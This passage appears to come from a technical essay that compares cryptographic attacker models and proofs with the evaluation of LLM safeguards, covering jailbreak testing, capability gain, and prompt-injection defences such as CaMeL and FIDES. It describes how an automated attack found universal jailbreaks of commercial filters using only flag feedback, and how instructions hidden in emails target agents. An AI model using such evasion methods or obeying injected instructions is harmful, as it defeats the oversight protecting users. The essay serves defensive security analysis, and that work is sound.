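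But if a judge were accurate, fast and cheap, the developer would run it on every answer and block whatever it rejected. Villa and colleagues' boring component is a judge of this kind. A judge is useful for testing only if it has something the filter lacks, such as more time, expert knowledge, or an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. Attackers could also exploit a judge model's mistakes. If a bounty pays for every answer the judge rates as harmful, participants have a reason to look for answers that sound dangerous but don't work.

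A panel might have prevented the June dispute if Anthropic and the government had both agreed to it before the launch. But neither would have had much reason to accept a panel chosen by the other, since a panel's verdict convinces only those who trust the panel. The forgery against OCB2 needed no such agreement, because anyone could run it and see the receiver accept a false message. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners have since worked on a shared scale for jailbreak severity, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one too.

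### Capability gain and semantic security

Anthropic's argument that the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new has a parallel in cryptography, although neither Anthropic nor Villa and colleagues draw it. A cipher is semantically secure if the ciphertext doesn't help an attacker learn anything they couldn't have worked out without it. One could similarly call a safeguard secure if access to the model doesn't help an attacker do anything harmful that they couldn't have done without it. For a given harmful task, the capability gain would be:

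gain = P(success with the model and other tools) − P(success with other tools alone)

Both probabilities are for the best attacker with a stated amount of skill, time and money. If that attacker succeeds 12% of the time with the model and 10% without it, the gain is two percentage points.

Capability gain compares an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, whereas Villa and colleagues' advantage compares a system under attack with the same system when nobody is attacking it. The first comparison is closer to what a government wants to know. It also avoids two of the obstacles to writing φ. First, nobody has to judge separate answers, because only the completed task counts. An attacker gets no credit for one alarming paragraph but full credit for ten harmless answers that add up to a working attack. Second, it takes account of the other tools on the market. An attacker who uses a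 jailbroken model to find Log4Shell today has gained nothing from the jailbreak, just as an eavesdropper who could have guessed the message anyway has not broken the cipher.

The parallel with encryption weakens because a chatbot's honest users and its attackers read the same answers. The intended reader of an encrypted message has a key, so the definition can require the ciphertext to be useless to everyone else. A chatbot's developer wants its answers to help people do things they couldn't otherwise do, so the definition has to be limited to a list of harmful tasks, which somebody has to choose. Testing against a list is still easier than judging every answer. Testers can agree, for instance, on whether someone took control of a target computer, but they can't safely let volunteers carry out a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helped.

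Capability gain is also much harder to establish. To prove semantic security, cryptographers can give the attacker an encryption of meaningless text in place of the real message. If the attacker cannot tell the difference, the real ciphertext gave them nothing they could not have learned without it. Researchers have no equivalent way to determine what an attacker could do without a chatbot, so they have to compare groups of people or tools, and the best attackers may not be among them. Cryptographers also work with advantages as small as 2^-64, whereas an experiment with a few hundred people could not reliably detect a gain of two percentage points.

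After the Amazon report, Anthropic made an even simpler comparison. It reported which other models could match Fable 5's findings, but not how many attempts they needed or what those attempts cost. A model that finds in one attempt what others find in fifty could still be a real help to an attacker.

The biggest problem is that the baseline moves. An attacker's chances without Fable 5 depend on every other tool available, including models with weak safeguards, whereas what an eavesdropper can guess without the ciphertext doesn't depend on how good other people's ciphers are. If a competitor releases a powerful model that anyone can jailbreak for $300, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 falls, and Anthropic's claim becomes easier to defend even though Fable 5's safeguards are no better.

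The same reasoning can excuse a whole industry. Suppose five companies each sell a model that would help criminals carry out a certain attack, and no other tool would. If any one company withdrew its model, criminals could use the other four. Each company can correctly report that its model adds nothing, even though the attack would be impossible if none of the five existed.

A developer could avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example by comparing its model only with the tools available on a given date and excluding other companies' jailbroken models. The claim would then not change from month to month, and five companies could no longer use one another as an excuse. But as better tools appeared, the claim would increasingly overstate what an attacker gained from the model. Somebody would have to decide when to update the baseline, and developers would have an interest in that decision.

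## Specifying the attacker

Measuring capability gain requires first deciding whose capability to measure. A safeguard that stops an amateur may delay a team of specialists by only an afternoon, so any claim to resist attack has to describe the attacker. Cryptographers have a short list of standard attackers, ranked from weaker to stronger. In 1998 they saw the consequences of designing a system to resist a weaker attacker than the one it faced.

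### Four standard attackers

A ciphertext-only attacker has only intercepted encrypted messages. A known-plaintext attacker also knows what some of those messages say. A chosen-plaintext attacker can get messages of their choice encrypted, and a chosen-ciphertext attacker can also get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. Each can do everything the previous one can, so a cipher that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks also resists the other three, but one that resists only a weaker attacker may fail completely against the next.

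The Vigenère cipher is an easy example. Kasiski's method fails on "Michigan Technological University" encrypted with the keyword BOY. But someone who knows that the message begins with "Mic" can subtract those letters from the first three letters of the ciphertext, NWA, and get BOY. Attackers often know how a message begins, because correspondence and reports tend to open with the same phrases.

Attackers can also get the other side to encrypt something useful. In 1942 American codebreakers wanted to confirm that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the base there announce without encryption that its water plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

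An attacker who can get things decrypted is more powerful still, as a toy version of basic RSA shows. To encrypt a number, the sender raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 77, so the message 5 becomes 47. An attacker who intercepts 47 encrypts the number 3, which gives 31, then multiplies 47 by 31 and keeps the remainder, 71. If the key's owner agrees to decrypt 71, which looks unrelated to 47, the result is 15, and dividing by 3 gives the original message. With a realistic key, nobody knows how to recover a random message efficiently on an ordinary computer without this kind of help. The game for chosen-ciphertext attacks therefore has the referee decrypt anything the attacker submits except the target ciphertext. Basic RSA is still insecure under this rule, because the attacker can submit 71 instead of 47.

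These descriptions are exact enough for a computer to check whether an attack succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs break ciphers, gives a model a cipher's source code and lets it choose which game to try to win. The model writes an attack program, which the test runs automatically. In the key-recovery game, the program can request encryptions and decryptions, and it wins only if the key it outputs decrypts every test ciphertext correctly.

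### Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL

Before 1998, many people considered chosen-ciphertext attacks on public-key systems a theoretical problem, because it seemed unlikely that anyone would decrypt messages for a stranger. Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* then showed that an attacker could read other people's traffic by sending ciphertexts to web servers and using their responses.

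The attack concerned SSL, the predecessor of TLS. At the start of a connection, the browser chose a random secret, padded it to a fixed length and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. The padded message had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight non-zero bytes, another 0 and the secret. If the decrypted message did not fit this format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection.

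An eavesdropper could record one of these ciphertexts, alter it by the same kind of multiplication as in the toy example, and send the result to the server. Nearly every attempt produced an error. When one didn't, the attacker learned that the padded secret, multiplied by a known number, left a remainder beginning with 0 and 2. That ruled out some values of the secret, and each further success ruled out more until one remained. The attacker couldn't complete a connection without knowing the secret, but the server sent the error message before that stage.

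For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million attempts. Almost all of them were needed to find the first few successes, because a random ciphertext had the right format only about once in 360,000 tries. After that, about 11 attempts halved the remaining range. His experiments took between 300,000 and 2 million attempts. When Hal Finney checked three SSL servers, two leaked the necessary information. One of these performed all the right checks but sent different error messages depending on which check had failed.

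The textbook attacker receives a full decryption of each ciphertext, whereas this one received only a yes or no. SSL's designers did not treat error messages as information for an attacker, and their documentation didn't clearly specify which errors a server should report.

The same encryption was safer in other uses. *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), a statement from the company behind the standard, explained that the threat affected interactive servers, while the secure email standard S/MIME and the payment system SET were either not susceptible or already protected. An email program doesn't normally answer a million malformed messages from a stranger. An attacker model therefore has to account for where people use a system as well as its mathematics.

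*New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, a conference paper from 2000, reports that a new version of the standard followed, along with patches for people who kept the old one. The new version used OAEP, a padding scheme meant to resist chosen-ciphertext attackers, and resistance to them became a normal requirement for public-key encryption. Servers that kept the old padding could hide the leak by continuing with a random secret whenever the format was wrong, so every bad connection failed later and in the same way. Many implementations of this were faulty, and researchers were still finding vulnerable servers two decades later.

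### Side channels

Identical error messages may not be enough either. Bleichenbacher described a server that checks a message's format first and its digital signature second, and rejects the message if either is wrong. Messages with the right format take longer to reject because the server goes on to check the signature. An attacker who times the rejections can still learn whether the format was right.

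Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that tiny differences in calculation time could reveal a secret key. He and two colleagues later showed that power use could reveal one too. In a simple implementation of RSA, a chip squares a number for every bit of the key and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The two operations draw current in different patterns, so someone who measures a smart card's power use may be able to read the key from a graph of the measurements.

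Cryptographers call these leaks side channels. They lie outside all four standard attacker models, which describe the messages that go in and out of a cipher but not the machine that runs it. Engineers have to deal with them separately, for example by making a calculation take the same time whatever the key is.

### What an AI attacker model must fix

An LLM's attackers differ in more ways than a cipher's. A robustness claim should specify at least the following:

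| Part of the model | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends requests and reads the answers | Has a copy of the model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Cannot change the model | Can train it further |
| Queries and accounts | A few requests from one account | Hundreds of thousands from many accounts |
| Feedback | Learns only whether a request was blocked | Sees probabilities or internal scores |
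| Expertise | Copies published jailbreaks | Spends months developing new ones |
| Budget | Uses a free account | Can rent large amounts of computing power |
| Developer's response | Developer fixes flaws and bans accounts | Safeguards never change |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Someone who has them can run the model privately, without query limits or account closures, and can fine-tune it, meaning train it further, until it stops refusing requests. Fine-tuning needs its own row because some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither fine-tune the model nor write the opening words of its answer. The attack success rates they report may be too low for a service that allows either.

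The number of queries an attack takes depends partly on how the attacker selects which inputs to target. Evans presented an experiment with 1,000 pictures and a classifier trained to resist attack. An attacker who tried the pictures in random order needed about 24,000 queries to fool the classifier on ten of them, while one who started with the most promising pictures needed only about 20 queries.

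The feedback an attacker gets matters as much for AI filters as it did for SSL. Early research on image classifiers often assumed that the attacker could see the classifier's full scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) considered attackers who had few queries, saw only part of the scores or saw only the final label. Its attacks still fooled a standard classifier under each restriction, and they also fooled a commercial classifier from Google.

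*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that closely resembles Bleichenbacher's. The attacker learned only whether a filter had flagged each request. That was enough to find universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, using 660,000 queries that cost $330, and of GPT-5's input filter, using 800,000 queries that cost $210. A chatbot can't hide this information as easily as a web server can, because users can usually tell from the answer whether they got the help they asked for.

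This attack also shows why the table needs its last three rows. The queries were cheap, but the research behind them took months, and Anthropic had designed its classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and fewer queries. The result contradicts a claim about the classifiers only if the claim covered such an attacker. The attack also triggered a very large number of flags. If the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 requests and the developer had closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts, which might have cost far more than $330.

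Cryptographers don't normally specify an attacker's expertise, because their definitions already cover any program that even the most skilled attacker could write. AI developers rely on tests, whose results depend on the testers' skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology behind FAR.AI's comparison of models, therefore tried 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known components and 500 assembled with expert guidance, and counted the universal jailbreaks from each group separately.

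### Small changes to pictures

The rule that limited attackers to small changes to a picture had some of the virtues of a cryptographic attacker model. Anyone could check whether an attack obeyed the rule, and raising the limit always made the attacker stronger.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that this attacker hardly resembled any real one. They found well over fifty papers that followed roughly the same rules, but no convincing real case in which an attacker needed changes that nobody could notice. Researchers often used the example of someone slightly altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that such a person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

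They proposed five levels of freedom, depending on what the attacker may submit:

- **A picture with changes nobody could notice.** They had no convincing example.
- **A changed version that keeps its content.** A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, and viewers won't mind.
- **Anything that looks genuine.** A banned visitor needs a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without making the guards suspicious.
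- **Anything with the right content.** A spammer can write any email that still delivers the advertisement.
- **Anything at all.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera whatever works.

An attacker has the least freedom when limited to unnoticeable changes and the most when there are no restrictions. The restrictions in between can't be ranked from strictest to loosest. Cropped footage of a boxing match keeps its content but may look odd, while a good disguise looks genuine but shows a different face.

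Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender acts, the defender can collect examples of it and train a filter to catch it, as happens with spam. But most of the papers they criticised seemed to require a defence to withstand every future attack without changes. A developer who has published an LLM's weights faces that harder task, while one who can update the model's filters every week has an easier one.

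Results from the small-change model are still useful as evidence of weakness, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes also fails against an attacker who can make those changes and others. They are not enough to show robustness, since a cropped picture might fool a classifier that resists tiny changes.

### The NIST and MLCommons taxonomies

Two more recent projects cover a wider range of attacks on LLMs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of its development, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, which includes LLMs, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to query it, and control of material it will read, such as web pages. Villa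 and colleagues include similar capabilities in their security game as on/off switches.

NIST's taxonomy covers threats that the picture model left out, including prompt injection and deliberate misuse. Vassilev and colleagues also note that how developers release a model affects what attackers can do. But their list of capabilities records kinds of power and not amounts, with no entry for money, skill or the number of queries. Someone who sends ten requests and someone who sends 660,000 both have "query access". The list is adequate for a shared vocabulary, which was the aim, but too coarse for a robustness claim.

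MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a taxonomy of jailbreaks in February 2026 as groundwork for a future benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier draft benchmark that used test questions written as if by either a naive or a knowledgeable user. These personas affect how a request is worded, but they don't specify how skilled the attacker is at getting past safeguards.

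The attacker in the newer taxonomy is an ordinary user who sends one message and has no inside knowledge of the system. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how the message tries to get past the safeguards, for example by rewording or disguising a request. Each message belongs to exactly one category, so that different testers classify it the same way. Consistent classification matters because a model's score can rise when a new version of a benchmark contains a different mix of attacks, even though the model is no more robust.

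Still, the categories describe methods, and nobody can rank them by strength. A model that recognises disguised requests may be fooled by reworded ones.

The limit of one message also excludes many realistic attackers. Maple and colleagues leave out conversations because it is harder to label attacks and repeat tests when the attacker adapts to each answer. They acknowledge that such attacks are an important threat, and adaptive attackers caused most of the failures in the re-tests of published defences. Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5, by contrast, allowed 400 turns. Maple and colleagues also exclude prompt injection, fine-tuning and attacks in several languages. They write that their methods cannot yet support strong claims about robustness, partly because automated judges may be less reliable on some kinds of attack than on others.

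### Whether AI attackers can be ranked

Some parts of an AI attacker model can be ordered from weaker to stronger attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. It distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule. The experiments test only attackers who don't know about the defence, and the paper doesn't claim robustness against those who know the rule. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's answers, those who also see its probabilities and those who have full access to its internals.

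The full list of attackers can't be ranked this way. An amateur with a model's weights and a weekend to work can do things that a team of specialists with only a chat window cannot, and vice versa. A stranger who hides instructions in an email may reach someone else's agent but usually can't see how it responds, while a customer sees every response but may have no way into another person's inbox.

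Cryptographers have a mild version of this problem. Matsui's shortcut for breaking DES needs about 2^43 known messages. An attacker who can choose messages but gets only a thousand can't use it, even though choosing messages is a greater power than knowing them. Cryptographers handle this by fixing the kind of attacker and stating the result in terms of the number of messages, as in the bound for counter mode. AI researchers have no formula for how many extra queries would make up for a lack of skill.

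Without a ranking of attackers by strength, a test against one can't replace a test against another. A cipher that resists chosen-ciphertext attackers doesn't need a separate test against eavesdroppers. But more than 1,000 hours of failed attempts by participants in the Fable 5 bounty are little evidence of how the system would hold up against someone with months to build an automated attack, or someone who uses prompt injection.

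Testers also lose a way of catching mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so the test of the stronger attacker must have missed something. This check works only when one attacker can do everything the other can. Attacks that use full access to an LLM's internals are still unreliable, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly with text. A low success rate for an attacker with the weights may therefore reflect a poor attack, so the check is worth applying to LLMs where possible.

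If developers tried to avoid the problem by assuming the strongest attacker in every row of the table, almost every model would fail. An attacker who has an LLM's weights can leave out the company's filters and monitoring, and can train away the refusals. Results against that attacker wouldn't help customers choose between two models that run on company servers. Cryptographers could adopt the chosen-ciphertext attacker more easily because better padding for RSA required little extra work.

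A better option is to agree on a few fully specified attackers, each with all the resources of the one before and more. The weakest might have one account and a collection of published jailbreaks. The next might add specialist skills, 100 accounts and 100,000 queries, and the strongest might add a million more queries and six months of work. As long as the developer could patch flaws and ban accounts to the same extent in each case, a robustness claim about the strongest attacker would cover the other two. It would not cover someone who had stolen the weights or planted instructions in an email, so those attackers would require separate claims.

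## What can be proved about AI systems

Testers can report only on the attacks they tried, however carefully a claim describes the attacker. For a few narrow properties of AI systems, researchers have proofs that cover every attack within stated limits. These proofs concern how a classifier responds to small changes in a picture, how much a model reveals about one person's data, and which data can influence an agent's actions. None of them requires judging whether an answer is harmful. Cryptographers have proved some negative results about filters that do have to judge this.

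### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives an ordinary image classifier a provable guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a picture and adds noise to each, shifting every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label is the answer.

An attacker who alters the picture slightly also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Suppose a share p of the copies gets the label "cat". In the worst case for the defender, all the other copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker is moving. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. "Cat" loses its majority only once the attacker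 has moved the picture all the way to the boundary, with half the copies on each side. With two possible labels, no alteration smaller than this distance can change the answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. To measure an alteration, the defender squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker could reach 0.64 by changing one value by almost two-thirds of its range, or all of them by about 3 steps out of 256. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes every value by 8 steps, which a common rule allows.

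The defender has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are labeled "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, R rises only to 1.91, even if all of them are labeled "cat". More noise increases R for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to label, so p falls.

Smoothing works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Other methods calculate how a range of inputs would pass through each layer of the network. These methods need no sampling, but they require special training and take too much time and memory for large models.

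Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that such certificates do not yet make a model secure. A certificate applies to the picture the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it "dog", smoothing can certify that label, and R then describes how far the altered picture is from getting a different label, perhaps the right one. They also imagine a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every picture the same label with p = 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every picture would still get a certificate of 0.34.

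Users can also misunderstand what a certificate covers. Rotating a picture hardly affects what it shows but can change many colour values a lot, so the guarantee may not apply. An attacker who can see the certificates can also skip the alterations they rule out. Cullen and colleagues worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions, and that the result may be "more security theater than actual security".

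None of this contradicts the theorem. On a labeled test set, researchers can report the share of pictures that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies to a given distance, and anyone can check that figure. But a classifier in use receives unlabeled pictures, which is the problem Evans pointed out in 2019.

Researchers have begun to extend certificates to text, covering a limited number of edits. Such a certificate could show that changing up to three characters in a particular prompt would not alter how a filter classifies it. That might help against spammers who misspell words, but someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

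### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a published result, such as a trained model, can depend on any one person's data. It is the clearest case of a cryptographic style of definition becoming established in machine learning, because it compares two situations and limits how well any attacker can tell them apart.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

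P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The probabilities come from randomness that the procedure deliberately adds. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the finished model leads an insurer to reject Alice if the dataset contains Bob's record instead of hers. With her record, the chance is at most 27%. An attacker who starts out thinking the dataset is equally likely to contain Alice's record or Bob's can become at most 73% sure which it contains after studying the model. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that it contains Alice's can become at most 2.7% sure. These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has and whatever else the attacker knows.

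A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question shows how this can work. If each person tells the truth with 73% probability and lies otherwise, the survey has an ε of 1. If the true answer is yes for 30% of people, about 41% will say yes, and the researcher can work backwards to 30%. With 1,000 people, the lies increase the typical error from about 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Developers can apply a similar principle when training a model, by limiting how much each record can affect each training step and adding noise to their combined effect.

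Villa and colleagues describe a version of the definition as a game. The attacker chooses all the training records but one, and proposes two candidates for the last. The referee tosses a coin to pick a candidate, trains the model and gives it to the attacker, who guesses which candidate was used. This is very close to the secrecy game for ciphers, with a trained model in place of the ciphertext. If ε is 1, the attacker can win up to 73% of the time, an advantage of 0.46, which would be unacceptable in a cipher.

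But ε can't be as tiny as a cryptographer would like, because a model that kept every record almost perfectly secret could learn very little from its data, as in the example of the cat and dog classifier.

The definition lets an organisation keep a running total of ε, because two analyses of the same data, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of at most 2. Anyone who can reliably win the game more often than the limit allows has refuted the claim, and nobody has to judge whether the model's output was acceptable. Cullen and colleagues present OpenDP, an open-source project that checks both code and proofs, as a model for certified robustness, and report that researchers and developers adopted it quickly.

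Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what follows from one record's presence in the data. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more whether or not that person took part. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because replacing n records can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(nε). If ε is 1 for each document, a phone number that appears in 20 training documents has a limit of e^20, or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. A developer can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 10, although that allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Researchers have also attacked software implementations by exploiting the way computers round numbers.

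Villa and colleagues object that the definition treats every record as confidential, which is more than most people need. Developers could instead remove confidential records before training or block answers that reveal them. But both approaches require someone to identify what is confidential, which is another judgement about content.

### Agents under outside rules

An agent's developer can also set rules for where data may go, depending on where it came from. For example, a rule might forbid using text from a stranger's email to choose who receives a payment. An ordinary program can enforce this rule by tracking which data came from the email, without judging the email's content.

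In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has the privileged model turn the user's request into a program before it reads anything else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can then influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, but cannot add a new one.

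FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers presented the same year, plans one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

1. The planning model asks to read the emails. FIDES labels them untrusted, stores them and tells the planner only the name of the storage slot.
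2. The planner has a quarantined model summarise the contents of that slot. FIDES stores the summary in another slot, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planner asks to send the second slot's contents to the colleague. FIDES confirms that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it, and allows the message.

If an email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox, FIDES lets only a model without tools read them. FIDES also tracks who may read what. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, then text based on both may go only to Ben and Carla.

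On AgentDojo, 152 prompt injections succeeded against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES without its rule checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes against FIDES with the checks, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases where FIDES had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text.

A score of zero against fixed attacks would normally mean little, since MELON and PIGuard also scored zero until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. FIDES has better support because its rules apply whatever the untrusted text contains. But the labels have to be right, and Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used. A real-world developer has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

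The rules also block legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, and about 44% of the banking tasks are of this kind. If a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, the payment depends on untrusted text, so FIDES blocks it. The rules don't depend on the bill's content, so FIDES can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. Other tasks are lost because the model mishandles the storage slots, which a better model does less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

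CaMeL has similar drawbacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran the test with CaMeL's rules on where data may go switched off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching these rules on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

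Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair. In practice, an agent without such rules often has to ask its user before doing anything important, and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions. An agent with rules needs to ask only when an action would break one. They found that even basic rules could reduce approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to approve a source instead of separate actions, so an emailed to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. But the protection against anything hidden in that email then depends on how carefully the user read it.

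### Gaps in the guarantees for agents

FIDES does not stop an attacker from corrupting the text itself, for instance by making a summary empty. Costa and colleagues also exclude what an observer could learn from timing or from the order in which the agent uses its tools. According to Kolluri and colleagues, such systems have to trust the user, the planning model and the tools' own code.

Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks secrets. If a program changes a value only when some secret condition is true, an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL still labels that value as public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. CaMeL also restarts a program after a failure, and each failure can reveal one more bit of the secret.

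To avoid such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that, in every program written in it, changing data that an observer isn't allowed to see cannot change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their theorem is about the software that runs the agent, so it avoids the kind of mismatch that undermined Lindell's proof for Bluetooth. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL with its data rules turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two must have succeeded through something the theorem doesn't cover. For example, the language lets a programmer deliberately relabel untrusted data as trusted, and no proof can show that doing so was wise.

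A guarantee for one agent may not extend to several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that a hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents loses the guarantee if any tool returns untrusted data and users can ask the agents to pass results to one another. One agent may put untrusted data it has read into a request to a second agent, which then treats the whole request as trusted. OCB2 failed similarly, because its designer used a sound component in a way that the component's proof did not allow.

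Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data to each other separately. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably not very demanding. The argument for the design is better evidence of security than the zero success rate, but it assumes that the software tracks data correctly, and multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's tracking mistakes.

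### What cheap filters cannot do

Rules about data flow don't prevent jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the user, whom the system treats as trusted. Developers instead rely partly on filters, which must use little compute because they run on every request. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2026) examines what such filters can achieve in the worst case.

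Their main theorem is about filters that read the prompt before the model does. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of producing prompts that draw harmful answers from it, such that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. The filter's designer may study the model's answers beforehand but cannot see its weights. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

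A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and using more computers at once doesn't speed up the solution. Several candidate puzzles are based on problems that cryptographers already use for encryption. The theorem about filters that block prompts is a reduction, and it holds for any definition of harm, so it avoids the dispute over how to test for harm. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, under an added assumption about hidden watermarks that survive the rewriting.

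Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, which says only that some models cannot be protected by this kind of filter. Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider's filter should work for every model, so one exception is enough to rule it out. That is a good argument against a regulator who hopes to approve a single filter for the whole industry. But a developer needs a filter only for its own model, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial model is one of the exceptions.

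"Significantly faster" is also a stronger condition than it sounds. The gap is usually between t and t^c, where t is the time needed to solve the puzzle and c is a number between 0 and 1. If t is 10^12 steps and c is one half, the theorem rules out filters limited to about a million steps. It does not apply to a filter that uses a tenth as much computation as the model.

Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answer. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any model and any chosen prompt, there is a second model, about as fast as the original, and a measure of harm under which the second model's answers to harmful prompts count as harmful. No efficient filter can tell those answers from the original model's answers to the chosen prompt, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

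Villa and colleagues object that the proof changes both the model and the definition of harm to fit each other. Their framework fixes the definition of an acceptable answer first and requires a system to meet it when nobody is attacking. They argue that the altered model would fail this requirement, because it can answer innocent prompts in ways that the altered definition counts as harmful. The objection limits what people can conclude from the theorem without refuting it. The theorem describes a model built to deceive the filter, which might worry an auditor who distrusts a developer but is much less relevant to a developer filtering its own model's answers.

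Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. This fits the earlier result in which a few lines of ordinary code kept secrets from leaking in 15,000 attacks. The theorem matters for answers whose harm becomes clear only later, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

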